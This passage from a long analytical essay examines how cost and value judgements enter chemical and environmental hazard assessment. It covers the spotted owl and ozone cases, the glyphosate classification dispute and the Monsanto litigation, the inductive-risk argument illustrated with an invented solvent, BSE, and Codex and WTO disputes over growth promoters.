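The northern spotted owl is one of the few cases with direct evidence of interference. The owl lives in old forests that timber companies wanted to log, and FWS decided in 1987 not to list it. The next year, a federal judge found that decision arbitrary. In 1989 Congress's audit office reported that FWS managers had altered their biologists' report, removing material suggesting that the owl was at risk of extinction. FWS listed the owl in 1990. The legal bar on considering cost did not prevent the interference, but the judge could test the decision against it.

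Delays in listing are harder to challenge. The 1982 amendments that added "solely" also let the agencies postpone a listing that is "warranted but precluded" by more urgent ones. *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) found a median wait of about twelve years, although the Act envisages about two. *Waiting to Be Protected under the Endangered Species Act* (Ando, 1999) found that public opposition and support affected how long species waited. Opposition is only a rough proxy for cost, and some of the delay reflects small budgets, but Congress sets those budgets and is free to consider cost. From 2014 it used spending laws to stop FWS from listing the greater sage-grouse, whose range includes oil- and gas-producing areas.

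Red No. 3 took even longer. FDA banned it in cosmetics in 1990 on the same evidence and said it would act on food too, but took 35 years to do so. The delay does not necessarily show that cost mattered, because an agency that believes a dye is harmless to people has little reason to hurry anyway.

Cost can also enter through the choice of standard. Before 1987, EPA set limits for cancer-causing air pollutants under a provision that referred to protecting health but not to cost. Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, found that the cost of a limit nevertheless helped to predict whether EPA adopted it. In 1987 a court told EPA to ignore cost when deciding what level of risk was acceptable.

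The ozone standard is a more recent example. EPA's scientific advisers had recommended a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, and in 2011 the agency was ready to tighten the existing limit of 75. President Obama asked it to withdraw the draft, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. *Whitman* bars EPA from considering cost when it sets the standard, but the president could still delay the decision for economic reasons. EPA adopted a limit of 70 in 2015.

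### Whether an open cost test would be more honest

When *Whitman* was before the Supreme Court, a group of prominent economists, including the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, urged the Court to let EPA consider cost. Their case is strongest for pollutants with no safe level. Science cannot explain why the ozone limit should be 70 and not 65, so the choice must rest on something else. If cost is part of it, the public should be able to see and challenge the figures. Resources' *Clean Air* raises the question of how disproportionate a burden society is willing to bear for treating clean air as priceless.

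Defenders of the bar on considering cost can cite asbestos. The 1989 ban failed an explicit cost test, which allowed manufacturers to win without disputing that their product killed people. This is partly an argument against one badly designed test, since a law could require a reasonable comparison of costs without requiring a calculation for every milder option.

It is also doubtful that considering cost openly would weaken standards, although many on both sides assume it would. Livermore and Revesz (2014), in *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards*, compared EPA's air standards with the agency's own cost-benefit analyses and found that the analyses often supported stricter limits. If they are right, officials who worry about cost in private may give it more weight than they could justify in public.

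The ozone case also supports the bar on considering cost. Because the advisers had to say what health required without regard to cost, it was clear in 2011 that the president was putting the economy first. If the law had let EPA weigh cost, the agency could have announced 75 parts per billion as the best balance, and outsiders would have had more trouble telling how much protection it had given up.

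An open test is less useful where the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether velorine causes cancer. EPA already follows a compromise for air standards. Executive orders require the agency to publish a cost-benefit analysis of each major standard, but *Whitman* forbids the administrator to rely on that analysis. The public can read the analysis but has only the administrator's assurance that it did not affect the standard.

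## The glyphosate dispute and the difference between hazard and risk

Expert bodies can disagree for years about whether a chemical can cause cancer, even though the answer doesn't depend on cost. In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Most regulators have reached more reassuring conclusions. Some assessed the risk from residues in food, which is a different question, while others considered the same question as IARC and disagreed.

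A lot of money depends on the answer. Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup, which Monsanto developed and Bayer has sold since buying Monsanto in 2018. According to IARC's monograph on glyphosate, it is the most heavily used herbicide in the world, with more than 700,000 tonnes produced in 2012 and over 750 products containing it.

### What an IARC classification means

In the preamble to its monographs, IARC (2019) explains that a classification reflects the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, not how many cancers the agent causes or at what dose. "Probably" ranks above "possibly" only because the evidence is stronger. IARC puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco smoke, although smoking causes far more cancer.

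If velorine, the invented solvent, caused a thousand times fewer cancers at the same exposure, it would stay in the same group as long as the evidence was equally good. In practice the evidence would probably be worse, because small effects are harder to detect.

For each volume of the monographs, a working group of scientists rates three kinds of evidence: cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence, such as signs that the agent damages DNA. Human evidence is "sufficient" if it establishes a causal link, and "limited" if a causal link is credible but chance, bias or some other exposure could explain the pattern. Animal evidence is usually sufficient if malignant tumours increase in two species, or in two independent studies of one species.

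The group then combines the ratings. In simplified form, the 2019 rules are:

- Group 1, carcinogenic: sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence together with strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic: at least two of limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence, with at least one of them from exposed people or human cells
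- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic: only one of those three
- Group 3, not classifiable: most other agents, including many that scientists have barely studied

The experts who assessed glyphosate in 2015 worked under the 2006 edition of the preamble, which used the same groups. *Glyphosate Harmless Tool or Sneaky Poison* (Guyton, 2017) shows the same streams of evidence.

IARC identifies hazards even when the risk appears low, because exposure may be widespread and unmeasured. The agency gives no advice on regulation, but its preamble says that a hazard finding "should trigger some action", either directly or through a risk assessment.

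### The 2015 evaluation, stream by stream

Seventeen experts from eleven countries met from 3 to 10 March 2015 to evaluate glyphosate and four other pesticides, according to IARC.

The human evidence mainly concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Most of it came from case-control studies, which compare the past exposure reported by people with and without the disease. The comparison yields an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means roughly that exposed people were twice as likely to have the disease as unexposed people, and a ratio of 1 means that both groups were equally likely to have it.

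Studies in the United States, Canada and Sweden found more lymphoma among people who had used glyphosate. In Canada, the excess appeared among those who used it on more than two days a year, but the researchers had not adjusted for other pesticides. Three other studies did adjust for them, and their odds ratios were 2.1, 1.85 and 1.51. Only the first was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.0; the intervals for the other two included 1, so chance could explain them.

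The Agricultural Health Study, which follows thousands of American farmers and others who apply pesticides, found no association (odds ratio 1.1, confidence interval 0.7 to 1.9). That interval includes two of the three positive results, so the studies conflict less than they first appear to. The working group rated the human evidence as limited.

For animal evidence, the group relied on studies of pure glyphosate. One feeding study found that kidney tumours became more common in male mice as the dose rose. Another found the same trend for haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, again only in males. Of five feeding studies in rats, two found more benign tumours of the pancreas in males, two found no increase in any tumour, and one was too short to be useful. A sixth rat study, which gave glyphosate in drinking water, also found no increase. The group rated the animal evidence as sufficient,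 as IARC's rules normally allow when two independent studies find malignant tumours in one species.

The group found strong mechanistic evidence that glyphosate damages genetic material and causes oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that can harm cells. Most tests in human cells and mammals were positive, though tests in bacteria were consistently negative. In one study, blood samples from people in three of four areas showed more chromosomal damage after aircraft sprayed glyphosate products nearby than before.

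Kathryn Guyton, a senior toxicologist at IARC, told Scientific American (*Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer*) that limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence put glyphosate in Group 2A. The mechanistic evidence supported the classification, but the working group could have reached it without that support. The classification therefore depended on how the group rated the animal studies, and much of the later argument has been about those studies.

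### Findings about a different question

The main regulatory assessments differ in purpose. The table includes the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which advises on safe residues in food, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

| Body | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer? | Probably |
| JMPR, 2016 | Do residues in food pose a cancer risk? | Unlikely |
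| US EPA, 2017 | Can glyphosate cause cancer, and do its permitted uses pose a risk? | Not likely to cause cancer |
| ECHA, 2022 | Does glyphosate meet the EU's hazard criteria for a carcinogen? | No |
| EFSA, 2023 | Do the proposed uses pose risks that rule out approval? | No critical areas of concern |

The JMPR's conclusion is compatible with IARC's, although newspapers often presented the two as WHO bodies contradicting each other. The JMPR could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but judged a cancer risk from food unlikely. Farm workers can take little reassurance from that conclusion, because someone who sprays glyphosate for a living may absorb much more than someone who eats bread made from treated wheat.

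EFSA also assessed risk. EFSA's *Glyphosate* explains that a concern is "critical" only if it affects every proposed use, because only then does it prevent approval. EFSA's 2023 conclusion was therefore weaker than it sounded. *Report paves way for EU to renew glyphosate use* (2023) notes that EFSA found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, along with gaps in the data. Neither finding met EFSA's definition of "critical".

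### Disagreement about the hazard itself

IARC, ECHA and EPA all considered the hazard of glyphosate, so the difference between hazard and risk does not fully explain their disagreement.

ECHA's risk committee classifies chemicals only by their properties, without considering how likely people are to be exposed to them, as BfR's *Glyphosate EFSA information on re-evaluation as a plant protection active substance published* explains. In 2022 the committee concluded that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen, a mutagen or a reproductive toxicant, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Finds No Critical Health Concerns for Herbicide Glyphosate*. EFSA then used that classification in its own risk assessment, so the two conclusions are not fully independent.

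EPA has repeatedly found glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", according to Legal Newsline's *Justices side with Monsanto in Roundup labeling case*. In June 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the human health part of EPA's latest decision. EPA had said it could not reach a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which the judges found hard to reconcile with "not likely". They also found that EPA had discounted some animal tumours in ways its own guidelines did not support. EPA withdrew the decision but said its scientific findings had not changed.

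The bodies disagreed partly because they used different studies. IARC relies on publicly available evidence, while regulators also receive unpublished studies from manufacturers. A 2015 review by Helmut Greim and colleagues, one of whom worked for Monsanto, covered fourteen long-term rodent studies and found no sign that glyphosate caused cancer. IARC's group said the review gave too little detail for it to evaluate the studies that had not been published elsewhere. Regulators have more evidence, but outsiders have found theirs much harder to check.

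The bodies also interpreted the same tumours differently. In the mouse study of kidney tumours, which had about fifty males per group, tumours occurred in one untreated animal, none at the lowest dose, one at the middle dose and three at the highest. IARC's group tested whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. A trend this strong would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. Comparing only the highest-dose group with the untreated mice gives much weaker evidence, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three.

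EPA concluded that glyphosate had not caused the kidney tumours. Comparisons between single groups gave a weak result, and regulators point out that scientists test for many kinds of tumour, so some trends will appear by chance. The doses were also extreme, with mice in the highest group eating 4,500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, equivalent to 315 grams for a 70-kilogram person. The trend test is still a reasonable choice because it uses the results from every dose, but with so few tumours, one animal more or less could change the result.

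IARC and ECHA also disagree partly because they assessed different substances. Farmers buy glyphosate in formulations, mixed with other chemicals that help it stick to leaves and enter them. IARC counted studies of these formulations because people are exposed to them, whereas ECHA classified glyphosate alone. If an additive causes the harm, both classifications could be right. But additives cannot explain the disagreement over the animal evidence, because IARC based its rating of "sufficient" on studies of pure glyphosate.

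The human evidence has changed somewhat since 2015. A longer follow-up of the Agricultural Health Study, published in 2017, again found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. This weakens the case that glyphosate causes cancer, though it does not affect the evidence from mouse tumours or studies of DNA damage.

### Conflicts of interest and the retracted review

Each side accuses the other of bias. IARC does not let scientists with a conflict of interest vote on a classification or write about the cancer data, although it can invite them as specialists. One such specialist at the 2015 meeting later worked as a paid expert for lawyers suing Monsanto. Critics see this as evidence that the process was compromised, but he had no vote.

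Reuters compared the published chapter on animal studies with an earlier draft. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that strongly supports agricultural biotechnology, Reuters found ten changes, each of which removed a negative conclusion about glyphosate or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not establish who had made the changes. IARC replied that the group had revised its draft through ordinary scientific discussion, and that most of the deleted passages came from the review with a Monsanto co-author. In *Crucial misrepresentations about glyphosate continue to threaten agriculture*, on the same website, Kabat (2022) repeats the statistician Robert Tarone's charge that the group could reach its conclusion only by excluding rodent data that cleared glyphosate. The charge deserves an answer, but the changes alone do not prove bias, since any group that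 meets to revise a draft will make changes.

Campaigners made a similar complaint about the JMPR because the chairman of its 2016 meeting held a post at a research institute that had received money from Monsanto.

The best-documented problem concerns a 2000 article in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which reviewed the safety of Roundup and found no significant risk to human health. Documents that emerged in US litigation in 2017 indicated that Monsanto employees had written parts of it without being named as authors. Alexander Kaurov, a researcher who had studied the article's influence, explains in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that he asked the journal to retract it.

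The journal retracted the article in late November 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors, wrote that it was "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" and ignored other long-term studies available at the time, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. Nestle (2026) lists further grounds from his notice, including possible undisclosed payments to the authors and uncertainty over which passages Monsanto employees had written.

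Sixty-six scientists, several of them from chemical companies or consultancies, want the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that the retraction notice identifies no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, the original authors disclosed the omission, and later reviewers who saw those studies reached similar conclusions. They also accuse Kaurov and his co-author, Naomi Oreskes, of having ties to a foundation that supports litigation against industry.

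Their point about the missing studies is fair, but it does not answer the complaint about authorship. Readers will trust a review more if they think three outside scientists wrote it than if they know the manufacturer wrote part of it. Some of their supporting evidence is also less independent than it sounds. Greim, whose 2015 review they cite, is one of the sixty-six. *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (2016), which they also cite, describes its four expert panels as independent. Williams was again the lead author, and the journal later published an expression of concern because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

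The retraction probably makes little difference to the evidence on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Regulators mostly assess the underlying studies directly, and EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting of the review would not have changed its assessment. An EPA spokesman told The New Lede that the agency's new assessment, due for public comment in 2026, would not rely on the article (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). But many of the underlying studies also came from manufacturers, so the retraction is a good reason for independent scientists to examine them.

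### From a hazard finding to a warning label

IARC's findings are not legally binding in themselves, but California law gives them legal effect. Proposition 65, which the state's voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a list of known carcinogens. Because the law refers to the state's labour code, the list must include chemicals for which IARC has found sufficient evidence of cancer in people or animals. State officials cannot reject the finding or consider how useful the chemical is.

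California listed glyphosate in July 2017. Monsanto sued, arguing among other things that the state had handed its lawmaking power to a foreign body, and lost in the state courts. The state takes exposure into account only after it lists a chemical. A business does not have to warn people whose exposure stays below a level the state considers safe enough, which for glyphosate is 1,100 micrograms a day.

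EPA refused to approve labels that carried the warning, saying that it would be false and misleading. Glyphosate remains on the list, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit barred California from requiring the warning. The court held that making companies print a warning so scientifically controversial violates their constitutional right to free speech.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

Elsewhere in the United States, IARC's finding was used mainly as evidence in lawsuits. KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026) reports that the finding set off more than 100,000 cases. No law required the courts to accept it, so each plaintiff still had to persuade a jury that Roundup had caused their illness.

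John Durnell used Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in Missouri for failing to warn him, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. A state appeals court upheld the award. Monsanto appealed to the Supreme Court, citing the federal pesticide law, which bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones.

On 25 June 2026 the Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that when EPA approved the label without a cancer warning, it created a federal requirement that "cannot be altered by state law, including state tort suits" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell*). Durnell's claim in effect demanded a different label, so federal law barred it. The Court sent the case back to the Missouri appeals court (U.S. Supreme Court, *Monsanto Company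 v. John L. Durnell*, 2026).

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had misread the statute. According to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight* (2026), she argued that adding a cancer warning would not conflict with federal law and the decision left Durnell without a remedy. Her objection carries more weight if EPA's judgement is unreliable, and the Ninth Circuit had found serious faults in that judgement four years earlier.

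The Court did not decide whether Roundup causes cancer. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) explains that the ruling covers claims that a label lacked a health warning EPA had decided was unnecessary. The ruling therefore does not necessarily end other kinds of lawsuits over the product. Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports that the ruling cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of thousands of suits.

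Under the ruling, a jury can no longer hold a company liable for omitting a cancer warning that EPA considers unnecessary, even if the jury finds IARC's finding more convincing. EPA's finding therefore carries more legal weight, which gives both sides more reason to fight over its new assessment.

### The EU renewal of 2023

IARC's classification has no automatic legal effect in the European Union, but the EU's own classification does. Under its pesticide law, the EU generally cannot approve an active substance that it classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen unless exposure is negligible. A narrow exception covers serious threats to crops that farmers cannot control in any other way. If ECHA's committee had agreed with IARC and the Commission had adopted the committee's opinion, most uses of glyphosate would probably have become illegal, however small the risk from each.

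Because ECHA's committee found that glyphosate did not meet the criteria, the decision moved to EFSA's risk assessment. National governments then voted twice in autumn 2023 without reaching the required majority for or against renewal. In November, the Commission itself renewed the approval for ten years, until December 2033. Governments still authorise individual products, so each can restrict uses that threaten wildlife in its territory.

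### When the legal effect is automatic

The glyphosate dispute suggests only that people contest a hazard finding most where the law attaches consequences to it automatically. Monsanto could not keep glyphosate off California's list by arguing that exposure was low or that farmers needed it, so it had to attack either the finding or the law that relied on it. The EU's rule creates a similar incentive to fight over ECHA's classification, since a finding that a pesticide causes cancer leaves little room to argue about exposure and almost none to argue about value. The Delaney Clause had this effect too, although opponents of the saccharin ban got Congress to suspend it.

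Automatic effects explain only part of the dispute. At the same 2015 meeting, IARC put the insecticide malathion in Group 2A, and California listed it in 2016 by the same route. Malathion has caused far less dispute, probably because much less money depends on it. The largest sums at stake over glyphosate came from lawsuits in which IARC's finding had no automatic effect.

A law could make the automatic consequence of a hazard finding smaller by requiring only a risk assessment, which is one of the responses that IARC's preamble suggests. Manufacturers would then have less reason to attack the finding, because they could still argue about exposure. But people would go on using the chemical until the assessment was finished.

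## Whether scientific assessment can be kept free of economic judgement

The experts who disagreed about glyphosate had to decide whether a few mouse tumours were enough evidence. Some philosophers argue that such a decision always depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so it is never purely scientific. If they are right, a two-stage procedure cannot keep economic considerations completely out of its first stage, because one possible error is to burden an industry needlessly.

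### The argument from error costs

The classic version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has four premises:

1. Accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

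It follows that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would want much better evidence for the claim about the drug. He did not mean personal bias, which both sides of the debate wanted to minimise, or the choice of what to study.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to toxicology. False positives make a chemical look more dangerous than it is and lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, while false negatives lead to underregulation, which harms public health. In a given experiment, scientists can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A larger experiment reduces both, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

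### How the threshold moves

Suppose the evidence on velorine were less clear, and assessors thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it causes cancer. Suppose also that a finding of "hazardous" leads directly to the €60 million ban. If velorine is harmless, the ban wastes €60 million. If it causes cancer, the ban prevents twelve cases, worth €180 million at €15 million a case. Missing the hazard would therefore cost society €120 million, which is the €180 million minus the €60 million saved by not banning velorine.

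If *p* is the probability that velorine causes cancer, calling it hazardous is the better choice when

*p* × 120 > (1 − *p*) × 60

This is true when *p* is above one third. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs.

| Cost of the ban | Value of preventing twelve cases | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Probability needed |
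|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20m | €180m | €20m | €160m | 11% |
| €60m | €180m | €60m | €120m | 33% |
| €120m | €180m | €120m | €60m | 67% |
| €60m | €72m | €60m | €12m | 83% |

At 50 per cent, velorine counts as hazardous in the first two rows but not in the last two, although the evidence from rats is the same in all of them.

Few committees calculate anything like this. Scientists usually rely on a conventional cut-off, such as the 5 per cent significance level, under which a chemical with no effect will still produce a positive result one time in twenty. This level differs from *p*, but tightening it similarly produces fewer false alarms and more missed hazards. With a convention, scientists don't have to consider the trade-off each time, but the cut-off still favours one kind of error over the other.

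In the table, a finding leads straight to a ban. Under the Stockholm Convention, a positive risk profile only opens the next stage, so a false positive does less harm at that point. This is an advantage of having two stages, but much of it is lost if the people carrying out the second stage treat the finding as settled and aren't told how uncertain it was.

### Three readings of the same rat livers

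Douglas shows that these judgements begin long before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Her main example is a study of dioxin that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have evaluated its slides of female rat livers at least three times, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. They did so for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review had a new classification meant to make such slides easier to judge, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

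Pathologists can normally avoid favouring one result by examining slides without knowing which dose each animal received. In this case, the two higher doses of dioxin had visibly poisoned the livers, so an expert could tell which slides came from those groups. Most of the borderline cases were in the same groups, so a pathologist could make dioxin look safer by calling them all benign, or more dangerous by calling them all malignant.

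Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe threshold. The lowest dose in the rat study produced no significant increase in tumours, but each group had only 50 rats. If that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, there would be an average of half an extra case per group, too few for the study to detect. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed roughly a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Velorine's assessors must likewise choose between assuming a threshold and assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose.

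Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence scientists demand, but wanting something to be true is no reason to think it is. On her account, the €60 million could be one reason to resolve a borderline slide in velorine's favour, but never to call an obvious tumour benign. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a pathologist had kept to this distinction, which is a good practical reason not to tell the pathologist about the €60 million.

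### Reporting probabilities and setting policies in advance

One reply denies the first premise. Assessors could report that velorine has a 50 per cent chance of causing cancer and leave the COP to decide whether that is enough to list it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports 50 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 50 per cent, so the same problem returns. This answer is rather weak, because scientists can report a range, and an error of a few percentage points usually does less damage than a wrong verdict.

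Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. Part of the case concerns the form in which advisers have to report their results. IARC's categories illustrate this, because someone has to decide whether human evidence is "limited" or "sufficient".

Douglas has a better answer to the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. Scientists must classify the slides and choose a model before they can calculate a probability, and the people who receive the number may never learn about those choices. Assessors could report how the result changes under each choice, but ten disputed choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions, so in practice they can show only the few that matter most. MacGillivray (2019) still thinks value judgements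 should be made in a structured analysis of the decision, where people can see them, rather than informally within the risk assessment.

Another reply is that a government can set the error policy beforehand. It might instruct pathologists to count every borderline slide as a tumour, and assessors to assume there is no threshold unless they have strong evidence of one. The Red Book's proposed guidelines had a similar purpose. An assessor who follows such a rule does not have to consider the €60 million.

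A fixed rule of evidence still contains a value judgement, made by whoever wrote it, so it does not answer the philosophical objection. But it gives a listing procedure much of what it needs, because politically accountable people can write the rule in public, before anyone knows which company it will help. The drawback is that the rule requires the same evidence for a solvent that workshops could easily replace as for one that hospitals depend on. It also cannot cover every ambiguity, as the seven pathologists found in 1990.

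The argument from the consequences of error therefore refutes the claim that an assessment can be free of values. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower aim of preventing the cost of controlling a chemical from changing the finding about that chemical.

### Who draws the boundary

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, reached a related conclusion in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisory committees at American regulatory agencies. She argued that agencies, scientists and interest groups negotiate where science ends and policy begins. Whether a question is labelled science or policy helps determine who gets to decide it. The Stockholm dispute over brominated dioxins, where an objection about monitoring costs came up at the scientific stage, fits her account.

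Erik Millstone, a British researcher on food and chemicals policy, has focused on the choices that precede an assessment, such as which effects to look for, which studies to admit and how much proof to require. IARC and the EU's chemicals agency made different choices about glyphosate. Millstone wants policymakers to make these choices openly and tell the scientists about them before the assessment starts. If Jasanoff is right, such instructions will not fix the boundary permanently, but they would help outsiders notice when somebody moves it.

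The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) revisited the subject of the Red Book and gave EPA more practical advice. According to a National Research Council brief, the report kept the Red Book's overall concept but was meant to make assessments more useful to decision-makers. It recommended that an agency identify the possible regulatory options, and the criteria for choosing among them, before assessing a risk. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) endorsed this advice.

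For velorine, officials would first list the options: a ban, sealed machines and perhaps better ventilation. Assessors could then estimate exposure under each, without spending years refining a figure that would not affect the choice. But officials could leave options off the list. If they omit the ban because they think it too expensive, the assessment will not show how many cancers it would prevent. A procedure could reduce this risk by requiring every list to include a full ban. It could also withhold the costs of the options from assessors, though anyone who knew the industry could probably guess the costs.

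### BSE and the ministry that served two interests

The best-known case for separation is Britain's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that vets identified in cattle in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for supporting the farming industry and had a large part in food safety. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers went on reassuring the public for years. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which has killed 178 people in Britain.

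The warning about being wrong amounts to the argument that even a small probability can justify action when the possible harm is large enough. The government acted on this warning to some extent by banning the riskiest cattle offal from human food in 1989, but enforcement was poor for several years.

Accounts differ on whether the ministry's double role caused the failure. The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, concluded that the ministry had not favoured farmers at consumers' expense, and that officials sincerely believed the risk was remote and were too worried about causing alarm. Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone disagree in *BSE: Risk, Science and Governance* (2005), arguing that the ministry's concern about costs affected the advice it received. If they are right, appointing outside scientists was not enough, because the ministry could still influence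 what those scientists examined and what they felt able to recommend. On either account, the public could not reliably tell whether a reassurance about beef came from the evidence or from concern for the beef trade.

Britain responded in 2000 by separating consumer protection from the promotion of farming. It gave food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which assesses risks and also advises on how to control them. The European Union separated assessment from decision-making. Its 2002 food law created the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks and left the Commission and national governments to decide what to do about them. The EU's arrangement is more like a two-stage treaty procedure, but Britain's deals more directly with the alleged fault, a ministry's loyalty to an industry.

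### Codex and the votes on growth promoters

Codex Alimentarius has tried to make science decisive among governments with opposing interests. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*, its standards rest on scientific evidence, but it may also consider "other legitimate factors", such as those relevant to fair trade. The last of the four principles lets governments that agree about health but disagree about other considerations decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption. When the Commission adopted the principles in 1995, Spain, speaking for the European Community, tried to delete the last principle and failed.

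Delegates at the same meeting had to decide on residue limits for growth hormones in meat. The Europeans tried to postpone the decision and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that a secret vote contradicted the commission's promise of greater transparency.

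In 2012 the commission voted on ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean. A joint FAO/WHO expert committee had assessed the drug several times and recommended limits it considered safe. This time the European Union asked for the secret ballot. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records votes of 92 to 41 for secrecy, 68 to 64 to proceed, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. The last vote had seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

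The American report attributes the opposition mainly to consumer concerns and says the experts had settled nearly all the scientific issues. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) gives a scientific reason, that EFSA had found too little data to propose any limits and so could not rule out a risk to health. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, but they may both be partly true. How much data is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, and a government that does not want leaner pigs loses little by demanding more data. Because the ballot was secret, it is impossible to know how many of the 67 opponents doubted the science.

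A second dispute in 2012 concerned whether to assess a drug at all. Zilpaterol, another growth promoter, met every criterion for expert review. The EU and others objected that a review would waste time and money, since the EU would block any consensus on limits afterwards. The United States thought it wrong to judge a substance before the scientists had finished. FAO's legal counsel found no specific rule but advised following past practice, and the commission put the drug on the list for assessment.

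The experts found no evidence that residues within their recommended limits would harm consumers, and the commission adopted the limits in November 2023 (Jukes, *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 2023). The commission again needed a vote to do so (FAO, *46th session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopts new standards*, 2023). The EU had correctly predicted that there would be no consensus, but it was wrong to conclude that the assessment would be useless.

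Governments at the 2023 meeting also stopped work on guidance for applying the science principles. Leprêtre (2024) describes this as a pause until the chairs of Codex bodies have more experience, but according to the USDA report on the meeting, the discussion was concluded. After nearly thirty years, Codex still had no agreed way to decide when a "legitimate factor" should count.

### The Hormones ruling

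Codex limits are voluntary, but under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government that wants stricter rules has to base them on a risk assessment. The United States and Canada challenged the European Community's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

The first panel to hear the case treated risk assessment as a scientific examination, separate from the social value judgements that political bodies make in risk management. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body rejected this distinction, finding that it had "no textual basis" because the agreement never mentions risk management. It held that an assessment could cover matters that no laboratory can measure, including risk "in the real world where people live and work and die". An assessment did not have to show a minimum level of risk, and a government could sometimes rely in good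 faith on a minority scientific opinion.

The European Community still lost the case. Most of the studies it relied on had found the hormones safe if farmers followed good practice. It argued that some farmers would misuse them and that inspectors would struggle to detect this. The Appellate Body accepted that an assessment could cover such risks, but found that the Community had not assessed them.

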